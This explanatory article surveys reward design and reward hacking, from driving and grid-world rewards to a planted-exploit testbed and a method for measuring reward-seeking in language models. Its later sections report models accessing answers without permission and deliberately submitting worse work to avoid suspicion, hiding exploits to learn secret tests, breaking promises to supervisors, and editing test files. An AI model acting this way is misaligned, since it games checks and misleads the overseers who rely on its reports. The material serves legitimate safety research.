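Designers can also ask what the easiest way to get a high score would be, and what it would sacrifice. If a car is rewarded for progress and the reward ignores the passengers, the easiest way is to accelerate and brake hard. A reward can also count something twice. If it penalizes both collisions and repair costs, it counts damage to the car twice but injuries to other people only once. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into separate harms and removing the share that repair costs already cover.

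Rewards for driving style are another common source of easy points. At least 13 of the 19 publications used them, for example by rewarding the car for keeping to the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the car stayed near the middle of the track when a faster line was available, and its designers attributed this partly to their reward.

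Eight of these 13 publications were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of the eight explicitly separated such hints from the objective. Knox and colleagues recommend writing down the true reward first, adding any hints separately, and reporting the return under both. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a trained car drives badly because it learned badly or because the hints rewarded bad driving.

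### What to watch during training

Checks on paper cover only the behaviours that designers think of. Once training starts, designers need a measure of the objective that is never part of the reward, taken on tasks the agent doesn't train on. The warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while this held-out measure levels off or falls, as happened with the film-editing agent that had the fixed step reward.

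The held-out set must be large enough to detect a drop in the success rate. If the agent succeeds on about half of 100 tasks, the success rate has a standard error of 5 points, so a drop of 4 points may be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error is 1.6 points. Researchers often skip this calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

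Ulurmak and Kurban mainly warn that a test score can improve while the ability it is meant to measure remains uncertain, for instance because the model saw the test questions in training. The held-out measure is also a proxy. Designers who revise the reward every time the measure drops are slowly optimising it, so it makes sense to keep a second set of tasks to use rarely.

Designers should also read attempts, starting with the highest-scoring ones. If one attempt in 500 uses an exploit, a random sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing no example, but a successful exploit should rank near the top. When only success is rewarded, all successful attempts tie for the highest score, so designers have to sample from those.

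The exploit won't always be at the top of the ranking, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's safety report on its language model Claude Mythos. The model accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

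When a reader finds odd behaviour in an attempt, Knox and colleagues suggest calculating the return twice, once for the attempt as it happened and once with the smallest change that removes the behaviour. Suppose a car weaves between lanes. If the return is lower with a straightened path, the reward favours weaving and needs repair. If the return is higher, the agent probably hasn't finished learning.

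### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Most designers train an agent, look at what it does, adjust the reward and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward this way. Knox and colleagues also obtained accounts of how the rewards in eight driving publications were designed, and all eight described the same process.

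A reward tuned like this may suit only the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues tested this with a version of Singh and colleagues' simulated animal, which can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Their reward had four numbers, one for each combination of hunger (hungry or fed) and thirst (thirsty or not). They tried 5,196 sets of numbers and judged each by how many steps the animal spent fed. They repeated the test with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms.

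Some rewards worked well in one setting and badly in another, and when Booth and colleagues ranked the rewards by performance, the rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated. They measured performance by how many time steps the animal spent fed over the whole of training, so some rewards may have ranked low because the animal learned slowly, even if it behaved well by the end. But slow learning is usually what designers are trying to fix when they tune a reward.

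If researchers tune a reward with one algorithm and then test a second algorithm on it, the comparison is unreliable because the first has an unfair advantage. Removing a component to see whether it helped is also an unreliable test, because the reward was tuned with the component in place.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a simple grid world, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the reward themselves. Of these experts, 68% overfitted their reward to the algorithm or settings they had chosen, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted.

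The experts tended to score each situation by how good it seemed, but the agent adds up the scores over time. Suppose the animal earns 1 at each step when fed, 0.5 when hungry but not thirsty, and −0.5 when both hungry and thirsty, which looks like a sensible order. A 20-step trip might take 6 steps to the food while not thirsty, 8 steps of eating, and 6 steps back to the water while hungry and thirsty, for 3 + 8 − 3 = 8 points. An animal that stays at the water and keeps drinking never eats, yet it earns 10 points over the same 20 steps.

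Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when designers use it to tune hints that they keep separate from the true reward, or to revise the true reward after an agent's behaviour changes their minds about what they want.

Short trial runs are a poor way to choose between rewards early in training. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly with a different candidate reward and compared the results. On a simulated robot-arm task with three candidates, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a dense reward, while later ones settled on a reward closer to the task. Agents trained from the start on the reward closer to the task peaked at a success score of 0.215 and ended at 0.022. Agents given a short warm-up on the dense reward before switching to that one peaked at 0.389 and ended at 0.163.

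Doubling the warm-up brought the peak back down to 0.233. Each figure averages eight runs that varied widely. When language models wrote the rewards, the best schedule depended on the set of candidates. An early trial can therefore pick a reward that helps an agent early in training but soon needs replacing.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Editing a reward by hand is slow and takes expertise that, say, a doctor designing a treatment policy may not have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate the editing with a method they call Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction *g*:

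repaired reward = original reward + *g*

The correction is a neural network that assigns a number to each move from one state to another. It starts at zero, and the method improves it in rounds:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Collect attempts from this agent and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask a person to compare pairs of attempts, one from each source.
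4. Retrain *g* on all the comparisons so far, and start again.

If the agent has found an exploit, the third step puts it next to ordinary behaviour, where a person has a good chance of noticing it.

A comparison shows that the reward ranked two attempts wrongly but leaves open which of them to rescore. Suppose a boat that circles earns 120 and one that finishes the race earns 100, and the person prefers the finisher. Lowering the circling boat's score by 30 would fix the order, and so would raising the finisher's by 30. Ordinary preference learning treats these repairs alike. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties to the training loss:

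loss = preference loss + λ₁ · L⁺ + λ₂ · L⁻

L⁺ covers pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly, and averages the squared corrections to both attempts. L⁻ covers the pairs it ranked wrongly, and counts only the squared correction to the preferred attempt. In the boat example, lowering the circler's score adds nothing to L⁻, while raising the finisher's by 30 adds 30² = 900. The method therefore usually removes undeserved reward, which suits most known exploits. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over the rounds, so the method can still make other corrections if the comparisons require them.

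Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a modest guarantee. If the comparisons are accurate and cover every pair of attempts, and the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. A worse policy would keep losing comparisons, so the correction would lower its return below the reference policy's, and the agent would have to change its policy.

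They tested the method on a small grid world and on three of Pan and colleagues' problems: traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. In the grid world, the agent should water tomatoes but can make dry ones look watered by visiting a sprinkler. For insulin, they used the patient's health as the true objective and the cost of treatment as the flawed proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' choice.

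The repaired rewards produced agents that beat the reference policy on all four problems. By the end, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and penalising distance from the reference policy. After only two rounds, it did much better than the alternatives on three problems and matched learning from scratch on traffic. Several of the alternatives swung between good and bad policies as they received more comparisons.

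Both parts of the method mattered. Without the two penalties, performance was lower and much less stable, because the correction also raised the reward for the reference policy's mistakes.

However, a program simulated the human comparisons, using the true reward with some randomness. A person might find it hard to say which of two insulin episodes is better, because each lasts 5,760 steps. Each method also had only three training runs, and training for longer on the repaired insulin reward eventually made the agent worse.

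### Planting an exploit on purpose

Researchers usually discover an exploit after the fact, which makes it hard to study what caused it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a cheap testbed in which the exploit is known in advance. The AI company trained Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, to write short texts that follow rules such as "exactly five sentences" or "no commas". Programs checked the rules and produced a visible reward. The model also earned a hidden reward if its text contained the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. Training used a mixture of the two:

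reward = (1 − *w*) · visible + *w* · hidden

If *w* = 0.2, a text with a visible reward of 0.9 would earn 0.72 without the word and 0.92 with it. The testbed records the two rewards separately, so researchers can see when the model starts using the exploit. A run of 100 training steps takes about half an hour and costs less than a dollar.

Prime Intellect kept the hidden reward the same and varied how hard the visible task was.

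| How the visible reward worked | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the texts contained the word |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, every rule required | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule was enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

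The exploit spread fastest where the model couldn't improve at the task, either because it always failed or because it already succeeded. As with small format rewards, when nothing else varies within a group, the word alone determines the advantages. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems held an exploit back, since those problems still left the model with plenty to learn.

Two obvious remedies backfired. The first banned words containing the letter "v", including "silver". This made the whole task harder, the visible reward stopped improving, and the exploit still became dominant. The second told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. Use of the exploit then began to rise sharply at step 41 instead of step 64, and at step 53 instead of step 66 in a model with 3 billion parameters. Mentioning metals may have made "silver" more likely to come up.

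Prime Intellect also tested how common an exploit has to be before training can amplify it. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run had a hidden reward for a different word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at first and in half of them after 18 steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 47.7% by step 100. The starting rates all correspond to whole numbers of stories out of 640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared in only one story at first. Even so, finding no exploit in a few hundred attempts before training doesn't show that the exploit is too rare to matter.

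Measuring how much the hidden reward varies within a group can't give an earlier warning of the exploit than counting the texts that contain the word. The variation was largest just as the exploit took over, which Prime Intellect defines as the point where half the texts contain the word. This is expected, because a yes-or-no outcome always varies most when the two answers are equally common.

The set-up makes exploiting the reward artificially easy. The model is rewarded directly for using the word, one word is enough, and using it barely interferes with the task. Real exploits can take many steps and some ingenuity. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any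 other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

### What a rewarded exploit can teach a model

A missed exploit may do harm beyond the task. Højmark and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, including those by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), training language models on open reward hacking made them behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. The proposed explanation is that the model learns to treat approval from the grader, the program or model that scores its work, as separate from doing what people asked.

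If so, the training instructions should matter as well as the reward. Inoculation prompting changes the instructions so that they no longer forbid what the reward encourages. The exploit then doesn't teach the model to go against its instructions. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, published a way to measure how strongly a model seeks reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as acting on what the model believes the grader rewards. Good behaviour alone can't reveal it, because a reward-seeking model will also help when it believes the grader rewards helping.

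The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then measured how much more often the behaviour appeared in the first copy than in the second. An earlier version, which described only one party's preference, didn't work because the model assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing.

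In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its coding task. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version used the tool after promising not to.

| Version of the model | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
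|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its other documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the task. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

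The researchers also ran tests with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the late version followed the grader's preferences more than the early one did. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less over training.

To see whether reward hacking itself has this effect, the researchers measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the test files. For one style choice, the average difference in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that had learned the exploit. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something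 broader than this exploit.

These experiments are also artificial in some ways. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Training on invented documents may change more about a model than the intended belief. The researchers also had to adjust their procedure extensively before it worked, so a small difference in a new model wouldn't show that it ignores its grader. When they checked the method on a model they had trained to please users, three of four tests wrongly indicated that the model slightly favoured the grader.

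If the results hold more widely, some of the tests designers rely on are less reliable. A model that behaves honestly because it expects a grader to reward honesty will pass an honesty test but may behave differently when nobody is grading. When designers penalise the exploits they detect, they can also teach the model to hide them.

Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement during training. A sudden rise could mean that the grader has begun to reward something the developers didn't intend, and it might appear before the exploit is common enough to find by reading attempts. They haven't yet tested whether the measurement gives a warning in time.
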